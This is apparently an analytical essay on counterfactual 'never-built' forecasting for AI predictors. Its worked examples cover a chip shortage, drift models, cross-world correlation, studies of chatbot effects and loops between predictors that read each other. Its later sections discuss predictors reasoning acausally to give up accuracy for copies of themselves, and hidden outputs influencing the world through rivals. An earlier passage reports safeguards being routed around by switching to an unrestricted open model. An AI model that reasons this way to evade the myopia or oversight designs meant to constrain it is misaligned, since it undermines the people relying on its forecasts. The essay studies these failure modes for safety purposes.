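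The chips that the missing developer would have bought are still for sale, which shortens the wait, since Ho considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. In the shortage example, a rival that had been waiting for chips could buy them and train sooner, which would also bring back some of the six percentage points that the developer's orders added. But even a follower that knows the whole recipe has to train a model, and Ho allows about three months for that, so a wait of a few weeks is plausible only if a rival's system is already in development.

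Competition also affects when developers release finished models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched flagship models within ten days in November 2026, and launches timed independently would rarely fall so close together. If OpenAI timed GPT-6.2 partly in response to Fable 5.2, it might have released GPT-6.2 later had Fable 5.2 not existed, even if the model was ready.

The expected wait for a substitute also depends on why the system was never built. A quarrel between founders doesn't affect competitors, but a law or an international agreement might stop them too. The 39% forecast for the unexplained absence is based on slow progress in chip manufacturing, which would hold back every developer. It should therefore be paired with a longer expected wait than the 14% forecast for the quarrel.

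### What users do when a model disappears

A leading model became unavailable for a while in June 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers after a US export control directive required it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Heloir Yan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After a US Government Directive* that every other Anthropic model stayed available. The nearest substitute was therefore Anthropic's own older model, which customers could use immediately.

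That substitute was weaker. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, calling Fable 5 the biggest improvement he had felt since Opus 4.5 the previous November. Cherny works for Anthropic, which is a reason to discount his praise somewhat.

Some users seem to have turned to Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models, use of the top American and Chinese developers' systems was about equal in May. In June, American use rose by two-thirds and Chinese use tripled, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. The article gives unpredictable access to American models as one reason for the spread of Chinese ones. The figures are weak evidence of switching, because American use also grew, Chinese models cost far less, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer,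 launched a strong new model, GLM-5.2, in June.

A clearer case involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a cyberattack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model that was already available and lacked those restrictions, according to a summary of RedMonk analysts' research in the Japanese outlet @IT (2026).

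Both cases provide little evidence about how long people would wait if nothing similar were available, because people fell back on systems that already existed. Fable was also on sale again by July, so nobody had much time or reason to build a replacement.

### Whether others would continue

Developers and officials often argue that stopping one system achieves little because others will carry on. Anthropic made a limited version of this argument about the June directive. Fortune (2026) reports that officials cited a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic believed the same technique would draw similar capabilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic was objecting to an order against its own product, and its claim covered only one narrow technique, so it doesn't follow that GPT-5.5 could replace Fable 5 in general.

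That month, OpenAI called for an international organisation that would enable "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted in Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. A developer that expected its own pause to slow the whole field would have less need of such an organisation. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, instead argues in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* that Chinese progress means the United States can't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

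A never-built forecast depends largely on how soon other developers would have built a similar system. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). That doesn't refute Amodei's estimate, because the benchmarks were general and his estimate was about cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute tested cyber skills that summer and put two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months is at the low end of Amodei's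 range.

There is also an argument that stopping could be useful even if only one developer did it. Transformer mentions a theory that Anthropic blocks outsiders from using Fable for frontier AI development because a big lead makes an eventual pause more likely and leaves time for safety research. This theory assumes that a substitute would take a long time to appear, while the claim that "others would continue" usually assumes it would appear soon. The record since GPT-4 suggests the wait is short for general ability, but no developer stopped during that period.

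### Ability, use, trust and behavior

A substitute that matches the missing system's benchmark scores may still not be used in its place. In July 2026, Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put the average benchmark gap between closed and open-weight models at only 3.3 percentage points. Yet 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed models and 57% open ones, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, which attributes the preference for closed models to the work of deploying, managing and governing a model. Some open models are also too large for most people who download them to run. Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3 calls for at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

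Use and trust matter for the chip forecast because a prediction moves the market only if buyers believe it. A new predictor has no record of past forecasts, and a yearly question about shortages lets it build one only slowly. Suppose a substitute of equal ability takes six months on average to arrive, then another six on average to gain the missing system's readers. The chance that buyers still have no trusted substitute after t months is then e^(−t/6)(1 + t/6). After a year, that chance is 41%, compared with a 13.5% chance that no equally able substitute has arrived. On average, buyers spend about 8.8 months of the first year without a trusted substitute, compared with 5.2 months without an equally able one. However, the substitute's developer buys chips before the system has any readers, so its orders affect the market long before its forecasts do.

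Systems with equal scores can also behave differently. GPT-6.2 Astra came close to Fable 5.2 on most published benchmarks, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most users disliked it, partly because it struggled to work out what they wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with. The most important behavior in a predictor is how it chooses among several forecasts that would each come true if announced. In the panic version of the shortage, a rival's system trained only for accuracy might announce 95% where the system that was never built would have announced 20%.

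## Measuring how far the imagined world drifts from the real one

The months before a substitute system arrives have lasting effects. Buyers who had no forecast in spring hold different stocks of chips in autumn than they do in the real world, even if they are reading a rival's forecasts by then. These effects add up to drift, the growing difference between the imagined world and the real one after the divergence date. The larger the drift, the less useful the real chip market is as evidence about the imagined one.

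### Where the differences come from

Some differences follow directly from the system's use, such as the buyers' stockpiling and the developer's chip orders. Someone with the developer's order book and a list of subscribers could estimate both fairly well.

Other people then respond to those effects. A chip maker that receives unusually large orders may add a production line, hire engineers and sign a long contract for electricity. The line remains after buyers have used up their stocks, and it affects where competitors invest next. These later effects are harder to trace, because the chip maker probably had other reasons to expand.

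Some differences would also be impossible to trace. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger slightly disturbs the weather, which delays a child's conception by seconds. A person with different genes is born, and the future changes a great deal. Removing an AI company would disturb the world far more than lifting a finger. Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of an AI's impact should count only the changes that somebody could predict.

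A forecaster can mostly ignore the untraceable differences too. Two years after the divergence date, it can't predict whether the imagined world has a drought in a particular summer, but it knows how often droughts occur, and that frequency is about the same in both worlds. However, it can no longer rely on the real record of that summer's weather. The full counterfactual carries last summer's drought over into the imagined world. This is reasonable if the worlds diverged a few days before the drought, but hard to defend if they diverged two years before, because almost any change to the world would have altered the weather by then.

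Measuring drift also requires deciding which differences count. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to summarise each world with billions of coarse features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and compare the two lists. One version measures drift as the expected size of the largest gap in any feature. The result depends heavily on which features are listed. If an AI's actions shift the Earth's balance very slightly, the planets' orbits will differ noticeably in a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, that change counts for more than the death of every human. A forecaster has an easier job because the relevant features depend on the question. For the chip shortage, they are stocks, orders, factories and demand.

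### Differences that fade and differences that compound

A simple model follows one such feature month by month. Let one unit be the gap that a single month without the system adds. Next month's gap is then r times this month's gap, plus one unit weighted by the chance that no substitute exists yet. With a mean wait of six months for a substitute, that chance is e^(−t/6) after t months, so

D(t + 1) = r × D(t) + e^(−t/6), starting from D(0) = 0

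The number r is the factor by which an existing gap is multiplied each month if nothing is added to it. Suppose the forecasts lead buyers to store an extra 10,000 chips each month, and buyers use up a tenth of the surplus each month. Then r is 0.9, and an existing gap halves in less than seven months. Suppose instead that chip makers invest the profits from extra orders in new production lines, and the profits from those lines in more lines, so that the gap in capacity grows by 5% a month. Then r is 1.05, and an existing gap doubles in about fourteen months.

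The first month adds one unit to the gap in either case. By the end of the year, that unit has shrunk to 0.31 if r is 0.9 and grown to 1.71 if r is 1.05. Over all twelve months, the total gap comes to about 2.7 units in stocks and 8.2 in capacity, where it is still growing. The gap in stocks peaks at 3.1 units after seven or eight months, when buyers start using up the surplus faster than the system's absence adds to the gap.

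| Mean wait for a substitute | Gap after a year, r = 0.9 | Gap after a year, r = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Six months | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| Twelve months | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| No substitute ever | 7.2 | 15.9 |

A substitute prevents new differences but doesn't remove existing ones. If those fade, the two worlds converge again. With a mean wait of six months for a substitute, the gap in stocks is about 0.03 units five years after the launch date. The gap in capacity is about 92 units, roughly a quarter of what it would be with no substitute. The 92 is not a serious estimate, because no industry grows by 5% a month indefinitely, but it shows how much a forecaster's guess about r matters over long periods. Choosing 1.05 instead of 0.9 makes the gap about three times as large after one year and almost 3,000 times as large after five.

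The model also assumes that a substitute has the same effects as the missing system. If the substitute instead leaves a tenth of the monthly difference in place, perhaps because its forecasts are slightly more pessimistic, the gaps after a year rise to 3.2 and 8.9 units. The gap in stocks then settles at one unit and never closes.

Quick substitution therefore keeps the imagined world close to the real one, which makes it easier to describe. If buyers have a rival's forecasts within two months, the imagined market soon looks like the real one, including the stockpiling that forecasts cause. This is useful for judging whether one developer's decision mattered, because it shows that removing one system changes little. Describing a market without machine forecasts requires removing the rivals as well, which causes the much larger drift in the last row of the table.

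### How much of the real record carries over

Suppose the year is over and there was a shortage. Would there have been one if nobody had built the system? The answer depends on how similarly chance and other unmeasured factors affect the outcome in the two worlds. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (Bodik, 2026) represents this similarity with the cross-world correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between the outcome under one condition and the outcome the same person or thing would have had under the other, after allowing for everything measured beforehand. Bodik gives the example of a patient who goes untreated and leaves hospital healthy. That patient would very probably have been healthy with treatment too, so the real outcome helps predict the imagined one.

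For chips, suppose that the average delivery time over the year has an expected value of 119 days in the real world and 113 days in the never-built world. Both have a standard deviation of 25 days and follow a normal curve, and an average above 140 days counts as a shortage. These figures reproduce the 20% chance of a shortage in the real world and the 14% chance after the founders' quarrel. The real average turns out to be 159 days, which is 40 days longer than expected. Bodik's formula carries a share ρ of that surprise over to the imagined world, so the expected delivery time there is

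113 + ρ × (159 − 119)

and the standard deviation falls from 25 days to 25 × √(1 − ρ²).

| ρ | Expected delivery time in the never-built world | Standard deviation | Chance of a shortage there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 113 days | 25 days | 14% |
| 0.5 | 133 days | 22 days | 37% |
| 0.9 | 149 days | 11 days | 80% |
| 1 | 153 days | 0 days | 100% |

If ρ is 0, the real outcome doesn't change the forecast made before the year began, but if ρ is near 1, the real shortage is strong evidence that the imagined world had one too.

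No amount of data on delivery times can show which row is right. Each year happens only once, either with the system or without it, so nobody observes both of the outcomes whose correlation matters. Bodik proves that two models can match on everything observable and still give different predictions for the imagined outcome. Even knowing ρ is not enough, because the calculation needs the whole pattern of dependence between the two worlds. The example also assumes a normal curve, which the data can't confirm.

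Every method relies on an assumption about ρ, whether or not its users notice. The plain intervention ignores what really happened, which corresponds to ρ = 0. A causal model that adds the same random noise to both worlds sets ρ to 1. The choice matters for the full counterfactual, which has to carry over some of the real outcome.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range. Hidden causes that affect both worlds raise the correlation, ρ. If they account for three-quarters of the unexplained variation in delivery times in each world and the rest is independent, ρ is 0.75. Bodik reports that in more than 30 real datasets the correlation was always positive and typically above 0.5. One of them, on twins, gave a range of 0.5 to 0.7. Such estimates need extra information, like detailed medical records for some of the patients. Where there is none, Bodik recommends trying a range of plausible values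 and checking whether the conclusion holds. Even a rough guess can help. In Bodik's experiments, when the true value lay between 0 and 1, methods that used a value off by up to 0.5 mostly beat methods that ignored the real outcome or carried it over in full. But more data doesn't remove the error from a badly wrong value.

These datasets are an imperfect guide to a never-built world because they contain many separate people, some treated and some not, whereas the chip market has only one history. The correlation between the real and imagined worlds should also fall over time. Right after the divergence date, it is close to 1 for almost everything. A year later, it may still be high for the number of chip factories, since most were already under construction, but close to 0 for the weather.

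### Scientific writing without chatbots

In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) estimated how scientists would have written if ChatGPT and similar language models had never appeared. Because the estimate removes a whole class of systems, it is closer to a world without AI than to one in which a single system was never built.

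Kobak and colleagues counted words in 14.4 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. For each word, they extended a straight line through its 2021 and 2022 frequencies to 2024, then compared the result with the actual frequency in the first half of 2024. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, might already have affected that year's abstracts.

The word "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected from the trend line. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected, so if language models caused the whole excess, they processed at least 4.5% of abstracts. Combining ten common marker words raised the excess to 11 points, and a separate set of 222 rarer words gave almost the same figure. Kobak and colleagues concluded that models had processed at least 10% of the abstracts. The true share is probably higher, since a processed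 abstract may contain none of the marker words.

Vocabulary changes every year, so the same projection was also run for 2013 to 2023. The Covid pandemic led to 189 unusually frequent words in 2021, and the first half of 2024 had 382. Nearly all the pandemic words were about the subject being studied, such as "remdesivir", while nearly all the 2024 words were matters of style, so a new research topic is an unlikely explanation for the 2024 words.

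The method's weak point is its assumptions. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, applies a similar method to 398,296 Korean abstracts and states two assumptions. The first is that every word would have stayed on its earlier trend if language models had not appeared. Lee tested this by projecting one to four years ahead within the period before ChatGPT, when the excess over the trend should have been zero, and found a false excess of 0.1 to 2.2 points for single words. The second is that the excess comes only from text that a model wrote or edited. This is harder to defend, because people copy one another. Lee cites research on podcasts and academic talks in which words typical of ChatGPT abruptly became more common in spontaneous speech.

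A measure of drift should include scientists' imitation of chatbot vocabulary, even though it causes errors in counts of abstracts processed by chatbots. A scientist who picked up "delve" from a colleague would not have done so in a world without chatbots. This indirect effect outlasts the direct effect of chatbots on the text they process.

The comparison goes out of date quickly because the marker words change. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, followed 638,937 preprints up to April 2026 and found that "delve" and "insight" rose and then fell, while the use of "across" kept accelerating. In Lee's Korean abstracts, the share containing a verb for "contribute" fell from 11.9% in 2025 to 7.8% in 2026, while other markers reached new highs. With a word list fixed in 2024, the two worlds could therefore appear to converge only because newer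 models use other words or because authors have learned to delete the well-known ones. Hubarava and Ineichen extend the pre-ChatGPT trend only to the end of 2024, although their data run sixteen months longer.

Estimates of the overall share of LLM-assisted papers have kept rising. Lee reports that Kobak's team later put it at 13.5% for 2024 abstracts. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) found excess vocabulary in 89% of biomedical papers by the end of 2025. Part of the increase comes from searching full texts, where LLM use is much easier to detect than in abstracts.

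### Programming questions without ChatGPT

A projection attributes everything that happened after 2022 to AI. Comparing two groups over the same period partly avoids this problem. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) uses such a comparison to estimate what would have happened to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask and answer questions, without one product, ChatGPT.

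Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, so a further fall after ChatGPT's release would not by itself show that ChatGPT caused it. The researchers compared Stack Overflow with four sites whose users had less opportunity or reason to switch. Two were its Russian edition and Segmentfault, a similar Chinese site, chosen because OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics sites, chosen because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow, after allowing for each site's own trend. If a holiday cuts activity by the same percentage on every site, the subtraction removes its effect.

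Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by about a third, from about 60,000 to 40,000, within six months of ChatGPT's release. After subtracting the change expected without ChatGPT, the estimated decline due to ChatGPT averaged 16% over the period and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023.

The comparison sites were never fully cut off from ChatGPT, because some people in Russia and China reached it through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. If those people also posted less, activity on the comparison sites fell too and the estimate of ChatGPT's effect is too low. The problem grew as Chinese developers released their own chatbots and chatbots improved at mathematics. The comparison sites then represented a world with substitutes for ChatGPT rather than one with little access to any chatbot. That is closer to a world in which ChatGPT was never built, but a comparison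 with it answers a different question from the one the researchers asked in 2023.

A later study, *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), compares Stack Overflow with its own earlier trend instead. After three years, the code in questions was about 4.9% more complex than the trend implied, across the 13 programming languages with enough data. The number of questions fell in all 30 languages studied, usually faster in those that previously had more questions. This method avoids contaminated comparison sites, but it again relies on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued.

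Stack Overflow is also a poor guide to other sites. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares Reddit communities where people ask for information with other Reddit communities. It rules out any decline larger than 3.4% in the months after ChatGPT's release. The large changes in the communities' activity came after the period compared, so the result doesn't rule out a later effect from chatbots. Still, a forecaster who applied Stack Overflow's 25% decline to online help-seeking in general would have been badly wrong about Reddit in early 2023.

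### The US economy without the data-center boom

A whole economy has no untouched comparison group, so economists use models. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) removed an industry's building boom, rather than any AI system, from the US economy. He cut spending on data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them back to its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the spending above that trend had reached 1.3% of GDP. He then ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model, which has 284 equations, with and without the extra spending.

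The boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went to imports, which add nothing to US GDP. Including the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom brings the effect to about 0.6% of GDP and 0.3 percentage points of unemployment.

Simple subtraction, by contrast, leaves very little GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP in that period but 92% of its growth, according to calculations by Furman that Fortune (2025) reported. Furman warned at the time that growth would probably not have been near zero without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown more. In this kind of substitution, other industries use some of the money, workers and power that one industry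 leaves unused.

Estimates of AI investment's share of US growth in 2025 range from about zero to 92%. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* attributes most of the disagreement to how economists treat imported equipment. The estimates also depend on which trend economists choose and what they include. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, estimate that US GDP was about 0.5 percentage points higher in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been on the 2011–2022 trend, but they also counted software, research and power construction.

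Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School goes much further. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," he says in IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*. He points to the size of the boom, which he expects to average about 2.8% of GDP, more than the railroads at their peak. But the boom's size alone doesn't show that the economy would be in recession without it, because most of the equipment is imported and other spending would have replaced part of the rest. In Furman's model, ending the boom and losing the related stock gains lowers growth by about half a percentage point the following year. His estimate seems better supported, though he stresses that it comes from only one model.

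In Furman's projections, if the extra spending holds steady at 1.6% of GDP, its effect on GDP levels off at about 0.45% by the end of 2028. In the model, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates when the economy overheats, which pulls it back towards its normal path. The drift model behaves similarly whenever r is below 1, because each addition fades and a steady monthly addition therefore leads to a steady gap.

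Furman leaves out productivity gains, which could compound. This omission probably matters little for 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, finds that AI's effects on productivity still appear small, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. If large gains arrive later, an estimate that counts only spending will understate AI's economic effect by more each year.

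A small effect on GDP can also coincide with a large effect on one market. Carollo and colleagues report that the boom has pushed up prices for things data centers need, such as memory chips. A world without the boom might have an economy only 0.3% smaller but noticeably lower chip prices. Removing a single developer would change both by less.

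## When other systems' forecasts determine the answer

Removing one developer removes its forecasts but not its rivals'. Buyers in the never-built world would still read the rivals' forecasts and stockpile because of them, so the system has to predict what other systems would publish. If those systems are also predicting what it would publish, its answer can end up being the self-consistent forecast that the baseline was meant to avoid.

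### Two predictors that read each other

Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own predictor about semiconductor prices. Each predictor answers as though nobody will see its own forecast, but it accounts for people seeing the other company's.

For the shortage, suppose buyers act on the average of the forecasts they can see, so two forecasts that agree move them no more than one. The first predictor leaves out its own forecast, p₁, but has to allow for the second's, p₂. The second does the reverse:

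p₁ = 0.2 + 0.5p₂

p₂ = 0.2 + 0.5p₁

The only solution is for both predictors to forecast 40%. If the first starts at 20% and the two then respond to each other in turn, they take the same steps as a single predictor that repeatedly corrects its public forecast for that forecast's own effect. Neither predictor accounts for the effect of its own forecast, yet both settle on 40% rather than the 20% that holds without any forecast.

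This assumes that buyers who lose one predictor use the other. Suppose instead that each buyer follows one predictor and would do without if it disappeared. With n equally popular predictors, removing one takes away 1/n of the reaction, so each predictor answers

p = 0.2 + 0.5p × (n − 1)/n

| Number of predictors | Each one's answer for a world without itself | Real chance of a shortage once all have published |
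|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 30% | 35% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| 10 | 36.4% | 38.2% |

With ten predictors, removing one makes little difference, even though its readers don't switch to another. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that in such a group, a predictor that answers as if its own forecasts were hidden becomes indistinguishable from one that doesn't assume this.

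Training can produce the same result. In the toy experiment in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), another version of Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper, if investors see a forecast of a company's profit, the profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 10 with no forecast, a predictor trained only on hidden forecasts learns to answer 10. The experiment had one predictor. If there were a second, whose forecasts investors could read whenever the first one's were hidden, the first would learn from profits of 7 plus 60% of the second's forecast. If the second learned in the same way, both would settle on 17.5.

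A predictor can form a loop with its own past forecasts. Suppose it publishes a shortage forecast every week, and each new forecast ignores its own effect but takes last week's forecast as given. Starting from 20%, the forecast reaches 38.75% in the fifth week. Removing the whole system from the predicted world prevents this, because it removes the past forecasts as well as the current one.

### What the rival would have published

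A rival's forecast is the same in the hidden-answer world as in reality, but it might have been different in the never-built world, because the rival would have had one fewer system to take into account.

If there are again two predictors, and each actually forecasts a world without itself, then without the first, the second would forecast a market with no predictors and publish 20%. Buyers would react to that forecast, so the first predictor's answer is 30%. With three predictors, each forecasts a market with the other two, which would both publish 30%, so its answer is 35%.

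This is the second version of the problem in Hudson and Treutlein. Each of n predictors forecasts a world containing the other n − 1, which puts its answer n steps into the process of forecasting forecasts. For the shortage, the answer is

0.4 − 0.2 × 0.5^(n−1)

or 38.75% with five predictors and 39.96% with ten. The strict never-built premise therefore does better than hiding an answer when there are only two predictors, and hardly better when there are many.

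A predictor's data contain only the forecasts that rivals actually published. Suppose a rival published 40% after reading this system's forecast of 30%. If the rival added half of that 30% to its own estimate for a market without forecasts, that estimate was 25%. It may reflect information this system lacks, perhaps about a fire at a factory. Ignoring the rival's forecast would discard that information, while accepting the full 40% would include the effect of the system's own forecast in its answer. Separating the information from that effect requires knowing how the rival makes its forecasts, which a competitor has little reason to reveal.

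### Forecasts that lock in or contradict each other

The loop is more dangerous when more than one forecast would come true if published. In the panic version of the shortage, buyers ignore forecasts below 50% and panic at anything higher, so 20% and 95% are both self-consistent. If a rival publishes 60% by mistake, a predictor that leaves itself out of the world it predicts answers 95%, because buyers will panic at the rival's forecast. The rival also leaves itself out, so it responds to that forecast by publishing 95% too. Both forecasts stay at 95% after the mistaken 60% is gone. Hudson and Treutlein describe a group of predictors as putting search power into finding a fixed point, and this group finds a bad one even though no member prefers it.

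They also write that fixed points are the only forecasts that would be an equilibrium between two such predictors. That is true of the original shortage example, but not of the government that releases emergency stocks when the published chance reaches 30%, which cuts the true chance from 40% to 5%. That case has no fixed point, yet two predictors that each leave themselves out can still reach an equilibrium, with the first publishing 5% and the second 40%. Without the first, the government would see 40% and release its stocks, so 5% is correct for the first predictor. Without the second, it would see 5% and keep them, so 40% is correct for the second. If the government goes by the average, 22.5%, it keeps its stocks, and the real chance is 40%.

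Theorists have studied programs that predict each other in a cycle. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes an idealised device that programs can query about whether another program's probability of outputting 1 is above some threshold. The device must return yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below. If they are equal, it may answer at random, which avoids the contradictions that arise when a program queries the device about its own output and then does the opposite of the answer.

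In the emergency-stocks example, suppose the government asks such a device whether the chance of a shortage is above 30% and releases the stocks if it answers yes. If the device answers yes with probability 2/7, the chance of a shortage is 40% − 35% × 2/7, which is exactly 30%, so the random answer is allowed. Randomness restores consistency, but more than one answer may be consistent, and something still has to choose between them. If the buyers in the panic version ask whether the chance is above 50%, the device would be consistent if it always answered no, always answered yes, or answered yes 40% of the time.

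### A replacement for the replacement

No second predictor has to exist yet. With a mean wait of six months, there is an 86.5% chance that a substitute system appears within a year. If it publishes the self-consistent 40%, the never-built answer is

0.135 × 20% + 0.865 × 40% = 37.3%

or about 37%. Removing the predictor has lowered the forecast by less than three percentage points from the 40% that it would have published about the real world. Taking the developer's own chip orders out of the case with no substitute only lowers the answer to 36.5%.

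The 37% is probably too high for a question about one particular year, because it is calculated as if buyers had read a substitute's forecasts since January even when the substitute arrives in December. If the effect is proportional to the time a substitute is available that year, which averages 6.8 months, the answer is about 31%. If we count only the roughly 3.2 months when buyers would also trust the substitute, it falls to about 25%.

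These figures treat the substitute's 40% as fixed. Hudson and Treutlein consider what happens if the substitute also answers for a world without itself. People in a world without the predictor would still want its answer, so they would build another and ask it the same thing. The new one would also answer for a world without itself, where it would expect people to build a third, and so on. Hudson and Treutlein expect the answers passed back along this chain to reach a fixed point, which the original predictor then reports, even if it is the only predictor ever built.

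Suppose each missing predictor has the same chance, s, of a replacement, and that every replacement reasons in the same way. If x is the never-built answer, each replacement also publishes x, and

x = 0.2 + 0.5 × s × x, so x = 0.2/(1 − 0.5s)

With s at 86.5%, x is 35.2%. It falls to 26.7% if a replacement is only as likely as not, and reaches 40% only if one is certain at every step. Each replacement takes months to build, so only a few could be built in the next year, compared with many over the next twenty. The answer to a question about the next twenty years is therefore closer to the fixed point.

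A real model might not follow the chain to its end. Hubinger and colleagues suggest it could stop after a certain number of steps, or replace the remaining forecasts with a prior guess. They don't think this is necessarily dangerous, but they worry that nobody knows how the model would choose the guess. In the shortage example, stopping after one replacement gives 28.7%, after two 32.4% and after three 34.0%, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell where the chain stopped.

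### Similar predictors with no contact

Every loop so far has required one system to take account of forecasts that another has published or will publish. Hubinger and colleagues point out that similarity between systems may be enough to create one. Developers train their models with much the same data and methods, so a model may predict that a rival's output will be close to its own, even in an imagined world where the model itself doesn't exist and so can't influence anything.

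In the panic version, suppose a predictor forecasts a world that contains a near-copy of it. If it assumes the copy will publish whatever it publishes, then answering 95% means the copy also publishes 95%, buyers panic and the shortage almost certainly happens. A system that minimises its expected error would therefore answer 95%, just as a lone predictor would. A predictor that instead treats the copy's forecast as already fixed but unknown, with 20% and 95% equally likely, answers 57.5% and has no influence over that forecast to exploit.

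The predictor gains from this only if the copy resembles it closely. Suppose the copy matches a forecast of 50% or more with probability c and otherwise publishes 20%. Announcing a high forecast then leads to a shortage with probability 0.2 + 0.75c. Even if the predictor announces exactly that probability, it does better than it would by announcing 20% only when c is above 80%. Two copies of one model could easily be that similar. We would need to test whether models from different developers are too, and the answer may vary by type of forecast.

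Researchers call this reasoning acausal because a system treats its own output as evidence about another system's output, even though it doesn't affect that output. Hudson and Treutlein hope that ordinary training produces a causal predictor, which ignores such links. But a clever acausal predictor would give the same answers on historical data, where no choice of forecast changes the outcome, so good performance in training can't show which kind of predictor developers have. Hubinger and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to control which way a model reasons.

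Hudson and Treutlein add that acausal reasoning can undo the safety benefit of myopia, which means optimizing only the accuracy of the current answer. A myopic predictor would normally have no reason to give a worse forecast now to make later ones easier. But it might do so if it reasoned acausally and took its own choice as evidence that its past and future copies were also giving up accuracy to help it.

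There may be less trouble than this if the predictor simply reports its estimate instead of aiming for the best expected score. Hudson and Treutlein think training may favor this because it requires less calculation, since a system that maximizes its score has to estimate the probabilities first. An honest predictor has no preference for 95% over 20%, but it still needs some way of choosing between them, and its near-copy may well choose in the same way.

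### Why removing one's own system is not enough

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model's output can still have an effect in a world where nobody looks at it, because other models can predict it. Suppose buyers never see the first predictor's forecast, but a rival model works out that it would have been 95% and publishes 95% for that reason. The hidden forecast has now affected the market through the rival's guess. They call this reflection, and they see no clean way to make a model ignore every situation of this kind.

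Assuming that a predictor was never built prevents the simplest form of reflection, in which it has to predict its own output. But the imagined world may still contain similar models, and another system may be built in the predictor's place. Excluding that replacement raises the same problem again. Hubinger and colleagues therefore conclude that ignoring the direct effects of a model's own predictions is insufficient, and that people probably have to ask about a world with no powerful AI at all. This condition is stricter than their requirement that the imagined world contain no hostile AI, because predicting even a well-behaved system's forecasts can lead to the same circularity.

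Other designs have the same gap. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues imagine a scenario in which the AI's output has no influence on reality, but every other developer's output still can. The later safety argument by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues doesn't depend on that scenario, but its guarantee covers only a single predictor. They leave to future work whether the guarantee holds when several of their predictors interact.

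How serious this is depends on the question. In the original shortage example, the loop moves the answer from 20% towards 40%, but it can settle at only one value, so no system's forecast can determine which outcome occurs. The forecast is wrong about a market without forecasts, but anyone who knows the size of the reaction can correct it. In the panic version, the loop can settle on a disaster, so the case for removing all powerful AI from the imagined world is much stronger for questions of that kind.

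### Four repairs and their costs

Four repairs are meant to break the loop. One removes powerful AI. Another keeps the predictors but supposes that nobody can ever read them. A third replaces a predictor with a very simple forecaster, and the last has developers jointly hide their answers. The table applies these repairs to two predictors whose buyers act on the average of the forecasts they can see.

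| Imagined world | Chance of a shortage |
|---|---|
| One answer hidden, the rival's public (no repair) | 40% |
| No powerful AI, but past chip orders stay | 20% |
| No powerful AI, and neither developer ordered chips | 8% |
| Predictors exist, but nobody can read them | 20% |
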